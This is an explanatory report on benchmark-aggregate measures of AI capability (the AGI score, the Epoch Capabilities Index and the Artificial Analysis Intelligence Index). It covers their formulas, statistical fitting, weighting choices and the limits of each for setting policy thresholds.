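# Benchmark-aggregate indices of AI capability and their use as policy thresholds

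## Two ways to put a number on general AI capability

An AI capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model does across many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam is a typical benchmark. It has 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects, each with a known answer that is easy to check but hard to look up, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). A model's score is the share of questions it gets right.

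Benchmarks tend to have short useful lives. The best model tested at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam scored 8.3%, and by February 2026 the record was 48.4%. Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out while playing. When it came out in spring 2026, top models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That autumn, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software and settings through which a tester runs a model). The 99.9% score is an example of saturation, in which the best models score so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them.

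Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that two models of different ability can both score 0% on a benchmark, just as they can both score 100%. A benchmark can only rank models that score between these extremes, and frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) pass through that range quickly. Tracking AI capability over several years therefore requires combining benchmarks.

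A government or an AI company may also want a single number so that it can set a threshold, a value above which a model triggers some duty, such as extra safety tests, a report to a regulator or a delayed release. Like a blood-alcohol limit for drivers, a threshold is only as good as the measurement it relies on.

There are two ways to score general AI capability. One is to define what a full score would mean and measure how much of that a model has achieved. The other is to use the results of many models on many tests to place each model relative to the rest.

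### The AGI score

The AGI (artificial general intelligence) score is the most fully developed example of a measure with a maximum score. AGI has many competing definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of cognitive skill. A score of 100% means that an AI meets this definition.

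To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed a map of human abilities from psychology, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory is based on a century of statistical work showing which mental test results rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. They took ten domains from it, gave each one 10 points out of 100, and divided those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the underlying rule), 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scored 7 out of 10 in this domain, with 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 points respectively.

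The total is a plain sum over the ten domains:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
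| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, accounted for ten points of the thirty-point gap between the two models. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for another thirteen. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because neither could remember weeks later what it had learned in one session.

The AGI score has no fixed question set, so it isn't a benchmark in the strict sense. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote task descriptions with examples, and a person decides whether a model can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. They chose this method because an automatic test usually covers its target ability poorly, and because they expect a task description to outlast any one set of questions. They openly accept that two graders can give the same model different scores.

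It also makes the score slow to update. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a year of newer models had no official score. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He thought ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps and that only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he gave no new score.

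### How much depends on the average

Adding up the ten domain scores is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence doesn't work this way. A perfect mathematics score doesn't make up for a system's lack of long-term memory.

Fourati's alternative is a family of averages with one adjustable number, *p*. Write each domain score as a percentage, so that GPT-5's 7 points out of 10 for reasoning become 70, and call the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀. Then:

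AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) replaces it. At *p* = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest domain score.

The score depends heavily on which mean is used. GPT-4 scores 27 under the arithmetic mean and 0 under the geometric mean. GPT-5 scores 58 under the arithmetic mean, 16 under the geometric mean and 0 under the harmonic mean. (Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, while the current version of the AGI paper gives 57%.) As a compromise, Fourati averages the scores over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

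GPT-5 scores zero in one of the ten domains, which makes the product of its scores zero, so its true geometric mean is 0, not 16. Fourati gets 16 by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. That choice is arbitrary, and it changes the result: a floor of one thousandth would give about 31, and one billionth about 8. The 24 has the same weakness, since it averages over a curve that uses the same floor.

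Small changes in the weakest domain also affect the arithmetic and geometric means very differently. Suppose a new model matched GPT-5 in every other domain but scored 30% on long-term memory storage, a case that Fourati simulates. On the published domain scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54. Judged by the geometric mean, most of the progress towards AGI so far would appear to have come from that one release.

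Fourati argues that the compromise figure is more accurate because it is close to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% (depending on the version of the model) on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and to GPT-4's 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the test, so a match between two such numbers could easily be luck.

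The underlying complaint is sound, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede it. They call equal weights one reasonable choice among several, and they warn that a model that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total. This helps readers but is less useful to someone drafting a rule, who needs a yes or no answer and so must either choose an average or set a minimum for every domain.

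### A fixed standard and a relative scale

The AGI score still has an advantage over an index, because it measures distance to a stated standard. Once the weights and the averaging method are settled, a reader can interpret a score of 57% without knowing about any other model, and the scale has an upper limit.

However, there are several standards to choose from. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also compare AI with people across ten abilities, but they use a different ten, including attention and social cognition, and give no overall score. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting what share of those people the AI beats on each ability. They criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for lacking robust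 comparisons with human performance. The criticism is fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues' definition describes a well-educated adult rather than drawing on results from a group of people who sat the tests. But Burnell and colleagues have so far published only a plan with hypothetical profiles, and they acknowledge that good tests for several of their abilities don't exist yet.

Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the result for the economic family was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources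 from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally shouldn't carry much weight. The dispute is real, however. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test.

An index avoids this argument because it sets no standard. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA index), from a company that tests AI models. Both give a model's position relative to other models and to a set of tests, and neither has a value that means "human level" or "finished".

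Of the two indices, only the ECI has no maximum. It grew out of the method of Ho and colleagues, who estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. A model that outperforms all earlier models on hard enough tests gets a higher estimate. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150.00 and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026, at 162.48. These scores are not percentages, and Epoch could double every score and add ten without changing how the models compare.

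The AA index is a weighted average of test results, with a maximum of 100. Its makers keep it useful by changing the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in the current index, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and another fourteen as "legacy". Humanity's Last Exam is now a legacy test, but a version called HLE-Diamond is in the current index. A score of 100 would therefore mean only full marks on whichever tests were in the index that year.

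### What a threshold needs from a measure

A measure of general AI capability must meet three conditions before anyone can base a rule on it. Measuring the same model again later should give the same score. The measure should still distinguish between models at the frontier, where the rule is meant to apply. And the threshold should correspond to something that matters, such as a danger or an ability that calls for precautions.

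The AGI score relies on human graders and on whichever tests are best at the time, so grading GPT-5 again in 2028 might not produce 57%, even though a fixed standard should in principle be repeatable. The slip from 58% to 57% is a small example of this problem, and it would matter if a policy threshold fell between the two. The problem is more obvious with an index, because an old model's score can change when Artificial Analysis swaps tests, even though the model itself has not changed.

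The indices are better than the AGI score at telling frontier models apart. GPT-5 already has full marks on the AGI score for mathematics and for reading and writing, so a model far better at both would score no higher in those domains. The total can still rise through the weaker domains, but only to 100%, so two models beyond human level in everything would tie. The ECI has no upper limit, but its precision is limited. Epoch puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71, with an uncertainty range from 158.95 to 164.88, so the 0.77-point difference between it and Claude Fable 5 is very weak evidence of which is more capable. A threshold set between their scores would cover one model and exclude the other more or less by chance.

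The hardest of the three to establish is whether the threshold marks something that matters, and neither kind of measure guarantees that it does. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score needs separate evidence for each of three uses: describing results, predicting something else and guiding a decision. One study it cites ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires written for humans and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions.

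The AGI score's name does not establish its relevance to policy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. They also list the ability to engineer a pandemic pathogen and the ability to attack critical infrastructure as separate milestones, which AI could reach before or after AGI. A rule that takes effect at a score of 95% might therefore come long after the danger it was meant to address. An index value is even harder to link to a specific danger, because a value such as 160 on the ECI corresponds to no particular ability until someone has checked what models at 160 can do.

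## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is computed

The ECI is computed from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each filled cell holds the fraction of available marks that the model earned. For example, Epoch AI records a score of 0.78 for GPT-5 mini on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a mathematics competition. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, GPT-5 mini scores 0.19 and the even smaller GPT-5 nano scores 0.08.

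Most model-benchmark pairs have no score. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802, so about four in five were missing. Few people would pay to run a 2023 model on a test it is certain to fail, or a 2026 model on a test its predecessors scored near the maximum on two years earlier.

Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, with the same set-up for every model. It copies other scores from independent leaderboards and takes many of the older ones from the reports that developers publish with their models. Developers can leave out results that make a model look bad, and Epoch accepts that relying on their reports alone could bias the index. It counts on its own tests and the leaderboards to reduce this bias, since those results are published however they turn out. Ho and colleagues also point out that outside scores for the same benchmark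 were often produced with different harnesses. Part of the gap between two models' scores may therefore come from the harness.

Each benchmark score must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena that give models Elo ratings. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also keeps old and easy ones, because a weak model's capability can be measured only on tests it can partly do. Epoch AI launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks, and its *Overview* put the number at 41 in June 2026.

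According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation uses no other inputs. The method makes no assumption about how capability relates to a model's release date, developer or training compute. It allows the index to fall from year to year, so a steady rise would be an empirical finding.

### From capability to expected score

One equation connects the table to the index:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the AI model's capability, and the estimate of *C* is the model's ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

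When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the bracketed term is zero and σ(0) is one half. Difficulty is therefore the capability at which the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score above 50% and a less capable one below.

Ho and colleagues explain that the slope reflects how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a slightly weak model fails most of them and a slightly stronger one passes most of them, so the curve is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy questions with very hard ones has a shallow curve, because each gain in capability lets a model answer only a few more questions.

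Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, the first of the puzzle series that now includes ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the expected scores are:

WeirdML: σ(0.08 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.368) ≈ 59%

ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966) ≈ 72%

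| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(A slope of exactly 0.21 would give 24% at ECI 140, so Epoch's 25% presumably comes from the unrounded figure.)

ARC-AGI separates models with ECI scores between 140 and 150 much better than WeirdML does. But it hardly separates models outside a fairly narrow range, while WeirdML can separate them over a range almost three times as wide. An index that has to cover several years of progress needs both kinds of benchmark.

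Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the equation, this means that ten more ECI points always multiply the odds of a score on a given benchmark (marks won divided by marks lost) by the same factor, which is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. A model that scores 50% on WeirdML would score 69% with ten more points and 83% with another ten, a gain of 19 percentage points followed by one of 14.

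### Comparing models that never took the same test

The ECI's equation is a standard formula from item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing. Comparing the raw marks of students who sat a hard paper with those of students who sat an easy one would be unfair, so these models put the students on a common scale by estimating their ability and the difficulty of the tests together.

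The method depends on some models having taken more than one benchmark. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks are assumed, for simplicity, to have a slope of 0.1, a score of 78% means that α(C − D) is about 1.27, which puts GPT-5 mini 12.7 points above the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME. A score of 19% corresponds to −1.45, which puts the difficulty of FrontierMath 14.5 points above GPT-5 mini. FrontierMath is therefore about 27 points harder than OTIS Mock AIME. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A new model that has taken only FrontierMath and scored 50% is therefore about 27 points ahead of an old model that has taken only OTIS Mock AIME and scored 50%, although the two have no test in common.

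In practice the slopes are also unknown and have to be estimated from the same table. Two models' scores on one benchmark are enough for a crude estimate if the models' capabilities are known. In one table, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano with a capability of 138.81 and a FrontierMath score of 8%, and GPT-5 mini with a capability of 141.96 and a score of 19%. The scores correspond to log-odds of −2.44 and −1.45. A rise of 0.99 over 3.15 points of capability gives FrontierMath a slope of about 0.31 and a difficulty of about 146.6. An estimate from only two scores is very unreliable, however. If GPT-5 nano had scored 10%, the slope would have been 0.24 and the difficulty about 148.

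Estimating a benchmark's difficulty requires knowing the models' capabilities, and vice versa, so the method estimates everything at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from which to estimate 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes). A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the scores.

Two models can be placed on the same scale only if a chain of shared benchmarks and shared models connects them. If the models split into two groups with no benchmarks in common, no calculation could place both groups on one scale. This is one reason Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Long chains are less reliable than short ones because each link adds some error. A comparison between a 2023 model and a 2026 model depends on many models in between.

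### Fixing the zero and the unit

The equation does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty changes neither the differences C − D nor the predicted scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. On WeirdML, a model with a capability of 150 has α(C − D) = 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368 before this change and 0.04 × 9.2 = 0.368 after it.

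Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by choosing values for two anchor models, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, is set at 130, and GPT-5 at 150. The scale needs two anchors because one would fix its position but not the size of a point, which is one twentieth of the gap between the two models.

In their paper, Ho and colleagues had settled the matter differently. They picked a benchmark, an old test of common sense called WinoGrande, and fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that raw scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. To convert a raw score *r* into an ECI value, stretch the scale until those two land on 130 and 150:

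ECI = 130 + 20 × (*r* − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

OpenAI's o3 model, at its high reasoning setting, had a raw score of 2.51. That makes 130 + 20 × 0.70/0.84, or about 146.7. The same conversion for a few other models gives results close to the values that Epoch AI listed on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Raw score in the 2025 paper | Converted to ECI | ECI listed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
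| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

One raw unit equals about 24 ECI points, so rounding to the nearest hundredth explains a few tenths of a point of disagreement. The rest probably comes from the newer data, since every refit can move the values slightly, and from some raw scores being for one particular reasoning setting. WinoGrande's difficulty is zero on the raw scale and about 87 on the ECI scale.

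Epoch gives no uncertainty range for the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because their values are fixed, even though their capability isn't known perfectly. Every other model's range describes its position relative to those two. The further a model is from both anchors, the more its score is affected by an error in the estimated gap between them. If the true gap were 5% wider than the estimate, a model listed at 170 should be at about 169, while a model listed at 151 would hardly move. This may partly explain why the range in the September table is only 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is right next to an anchor, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5.

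Epoch also warns that it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks are added. New anchors would change nearly every score but not the order of the models, so a rule that used a specific ECI value would also have to specify the anchors.

### The original fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation using regularised least squares. For each of the 1,324 filled cells, they squared the difference between the actual score and the score predicted by the equation, then added up the squares. To this sum they added a penalty, with a strength of 0.1, based on the squares of the estimated values. The fit is the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimises this total. The search starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and takes a few seconds.

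The penalty on large values keeps capability estimates finite. The logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so without the penalty, a higher capability would always fit slightly better for a model with perfect scores on every benchmark it has taken, and its best estimate would be infinite.

Least squares is simple and quick, but it has two drawbacks for an index that people want to base decisions on.

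The fitting method gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight at every score level. But a model that scores 94% when it was expected to score 99% has made six times as many mistakes as expected. That is much stronger evidence that the estimate is wrong than a score of 45% where 50% was expected, which is ordinary variation.

The fit also produces one best value for each model, with no indication of how reliable it is. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by checking how far they could move a model's capability before the fit became 5% worse, an arbitrary threshold. For the index itself, Epoch later used 500 bootstrap samples. Each is drawn at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and the whole statistical model is refitted to it to see how much the answers vary. Bootstrapping can give strange results when an AI model has few scores. In the September table, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max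 had an ECI of 143.8 with a range from 140.5 to 157.8. A range that extends 3 points down and 14 points up suggests that the estimate depended heavily on one or two scores.

### The Bayesian fit

Epoch replaced the method in November 2026, and Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry described the change in a report of 4 November. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch made the change because the new statistical model has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Barry had written about the ECI as an independent statistical consultant and, according to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, joined Epoch in May 2026 to manage it.

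Epoch kept the equation and the anchors but replaced least squares with a Bayesian analysis for estimating model capabilities and benchmark difficulties from the table. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value is before anyone looks at the data. It then reweights those values by how well they explain the data. This produces a probability distribution for each capability and difficulty, whereas least squares gave a single number for each.

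Epoch AI deliberately uses vague priors for capability and difficulty. Any value from −50 to 50 on the raw scale is equally plausible at the outset, so the benchmark scores determine the estimates. The slopes share a prior. Epoch AI uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes vary, which keeps the slope of a benchmark with only a few scores near the usual range. It estimates the noise in each benchmark the same way.

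That noise is the main addition. Even if the equation were exactly right, a model's score would not land exactly on the curve, and some benchmarks are more erratic than others. The new method estimates a separate noise level *n* for each benchmark, defined as the typical deviation (the standard deviation) when the expected score is 50%. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is

2*n* × √(μ(1 − μ))

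If *n* is 0.10, the central value in Epoch's prior for a typical benchmark, the standard deviation of actual scores is about 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90%, and 2 points at 99%. A model that scores 94% when 99% was expected is therefore two and a half standard deviations off, while one that scores 45% when 50% was expected is half a standard deviation off.

For the exact shape of this variation Epoch uses the beta distribution, a family of curves that live entirely between 0 and 1:

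score ~ Beta(μ*k*, (1 − μ)*k*), where *k* = (1 − 4*n*²) / (4*n*²)

The ~ sign means "varies according to". With *n* = 0.10, *k* is 24, and the scores of a model expected to get 50% follow Beta(12, 12), a symmetrical hump centred on 50%. A normal bell curve would be a worse choice because it would allow scores above 100%. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

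This allows a rough estimate of how precisely a single score measures a model's ECI. At a score of 50%, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If the noise is 10 percentage points on both, a single WeirdML score gives the model's ECI to within about 5 points, and a single ARC-AGI score to within about 2. At an expected score of 99%, the noise is lower but the curves are almost flat, so the uncertainty grows to about 25 ECI points for WeirdML and 10 for ARC-AGI.

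Epoch therefore gives a model an ECI only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation. All of a qualifying model's scores count, including those near 0 and 1. The old rule required only scores on four benchmarks, whatever their values. The new rule is harder for the best models to meet. On Epoch's figures, the expected ARC-AGI score passes 90% at an ECI of about 156, so ARC-AGI no longer counts towards the four for most models above that level. WeirdML should continue to count up to an ECI of about 173.

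No formula gives the resulting distributions directly, so Epoch draws samples from them, using four chains of 1,000 draws each. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that is plausible given the scores. Sampling can be slow because the unknowns are correlated. For example, if a benchmark is harder than it looked, the models that did well on it must be more capable. Epoch therefore does a short pilot run to estimate these correlations and uses them to speed up the main run. It accepts a fit only if the four chains agree, and otherwise reruns the sampling for longer.

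Epoch then rescales each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's published ECI is its average score across the draws. The published range is a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws. If the statistical model and its priors are right, the true value has a 90% chance of being in that range.

Every draw contains a value for every model, so anyone with the draws can count how often one model is ahead of another. If model A is ahead of model B in 3,000 of the 4,000 draws, the probability that A is more capable is 75%. Comparing the two published intervals can't give this figure. Two models well above GPT-5 share a source of error, the width of the gap between the anchors, which shifts both values in the same direction. Their intervals can therefore overlap a good deal even when the data are fairly clear about which model is ahead.

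The interval accounts for noisy scores and limited data, but its calculation assumes that the equation is correct. It would not widen if a developer had trained a model specifically to do well on the benchmarks in the table, which Epoch AI acknowledges can make some models look more capable than they are.

### The cost of using whole-benchmark averages

In educational testing, item response theory uses data on whether each student answered each question correctly, and every question has its own difficulty. The ECI uses only a model's average score on each benchmark. For MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with about 16,000 questions, that is one number per model.

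Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks publish nothing more detailed, and they preferred a wide range of benchmarks to a small set with full data. They acknowledge that, with averages, randomly splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double the weight of its questions, because each half would count as a separate benchmark.

If a model has scores on four equally informative benchmarks, each accounts for a quarter of the evidence. Splitting one of them in two raises its questions' share to two fifths. The model's estimated capability then moves towards the level implied by its score on that benchmark, even though it has answered no new questions. The uncertainty range also becomes about 11% narrower, because the method treats the five results as independent.

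The per-benchmark noise in the Bayesian fit doesn't solve this. It would help if halving a benchmark made its scores much noisier, but halving a test as large as MMLU adds very little noise. The random selection of questions shifts a score by about 0.4 percentage points with 16,000 questions and about 0.6 with 8,000. Most of the scatter around the curve must come from sources that both halves would share, such as differences in harness or a model's particular strengths.

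The ECI has no explicit weights, but the choice of benchmarks has much the same effect, even if nobody splits a benchmark deliberately. Whether a research group publishes its mathematics problems as one benchmark or two is partly a choice about presentation, and the number of benchmarks in a field depends on what researchers have found interesting or easy to test. Ho and colleagues think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

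Ho and colleagues suggest two remedies. Users can give more weight to the benchmarks they trust or care about, and the code is public. The better remedy would be to fit the model to results for individual questions, since a question has the same weight whichever benchmark it belongs to. That would take far more data than most developers and testers now release.

### Values at the frontier

GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with a score of 166 after its release in September 2026, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second at 164, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. The lead has changed since then. By mid-November the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

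A score of 166 puts GPT-6 Astra 16 points above GPT-5, which is four fifths of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Its lead over Fable 5.1 is much smaller, at only two points. On Epoch's example curves, a model at 164 should score about 82% on WeirdML and a model at 166 about 84%. On ARC-AGI, both should score between 98% and 99%. The difference in scores expected from a two-point lead is smaller than the ordinary noise in almost any single benchmark, so only a consistent pattern over many harder tests could establish the lead.

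## How the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is computed

The AA index needs no statistical fit. Artificial Analysis runs each model on the same nine evaluations, puts every result on a scale from 0 to 100, and takes a weighted average. In version 5.0.1, the current one in November 2026, four categories count for 25% each:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
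| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 tasks from long business projects, each ending in files to hand over |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 office workflows across simulated business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks based on long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to real open-source software, good enough for its maintainers to accept |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 technical tasks on a computer's command line |
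| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 research tasks on the command line, from five fields of science |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 factual questions: 10% for correct answers, 5% for not inventing them |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score that month, 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The median for comparable models was 40.

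### Putting unlike scores on one scale

Eight of the nine evaluations produce percentages, but these mean different things. On HLE-Diamond, a score is the share of questions a model gets right. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective completed, but a task scores zero if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task and gives credit only if an answer meets all of them. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would pass about a third of the tasks. Partly because of these scoring rules, the best model on GDP.pdf at the launch of version 5.0 scored 33%, while the best on AutomationBench-AA scored 78%.

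AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead. Elo ratings come from chess, where they turn the results of many games into a number for each player. Only differences between ratings matter. The expected share of wins for a player rated *d* points above an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 400-point lead in rating means ten-to-one odds of winning a game. In AA-Briefcase, a "game" is a comparison of two models' work on the same task. AI judges decide which has the better analysis and which the better presentation. They also check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail requirements, and Artificial Analysis converts the pass-or-fail results into simulated games. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports ratings of 1720 for Claude Opus 5 and 1574 for Claude Fable 5 on the first version of the test. With that 146-point lead, Opus 5 should win about 70% of comparisons.

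To include the rating in the index, Artificial Analysis converts it as follows:

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. The reference point is GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting, whose rating is fixed at 1000, which converts to 0.25. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led this test when version 5.0 came out, with a rating of 1812, which converts to about 0.66. The test has a weight of 15%, so this result adds 9.8 points to the model's index value.

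Dividing the AA-Briefcase Elo score by 2000 acts as a second weight on the benchmark. A 146-point Elo lead adds 1.1 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1000 instead, the same lead would add 2.2 points, even though AA-Briefcase's stated weight would still be 15%.

An Elo rating can change when new opponents join, even if nobody tests the model again. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model. This keeps old index values steady, but two models added months apart may have ratings from different pools of opponents. The company also reserves the right to change how it converts ratings as models improve.

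### A worked example

Raschka (2026), whose online gallery compares the designs of language models, lists category scores for Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral. It scored 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. Its index value is therefore

0.25 × 40.6 + 0.25 × 18.9 + 0.25 × 13.0 + 0.25 × 31.7 = 26.05

The official total is 26.0, which matches the sum to within rounding. Raschka warns that the two won't always match, because the AA-Briefcase rating on a model's page can change after Artificial Analysis has frozen the rating used in the index.

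Equal weights are only one reasonable choice. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis itself gave 34% to the category now called Knowledge Work, 24% each to Coding and Science, and 18% to General. Someone with a particular interest might instead give one category half the weight and split the rest equally. The results for Mistral Large 4 would be:

| Weights | Index value |
|---|---|
| Equal (version 5.0) | 26.0 |
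| June 2026 category weights | 27.2 |
| Half on Knowledge Work | 30.9 |
| Half on General | 27.9 |
| Half on Coding | 23.7 |
| Half on Science | 21.7 |

The highest and lowest values are nine points apart, even though the test results are the same. A threshold of 25 would cover the model under four of these six sets of weights. The effect is large because Mistral Large 4's scores vary widely between categories. A model with the same score in every category would get the same total under any weights.

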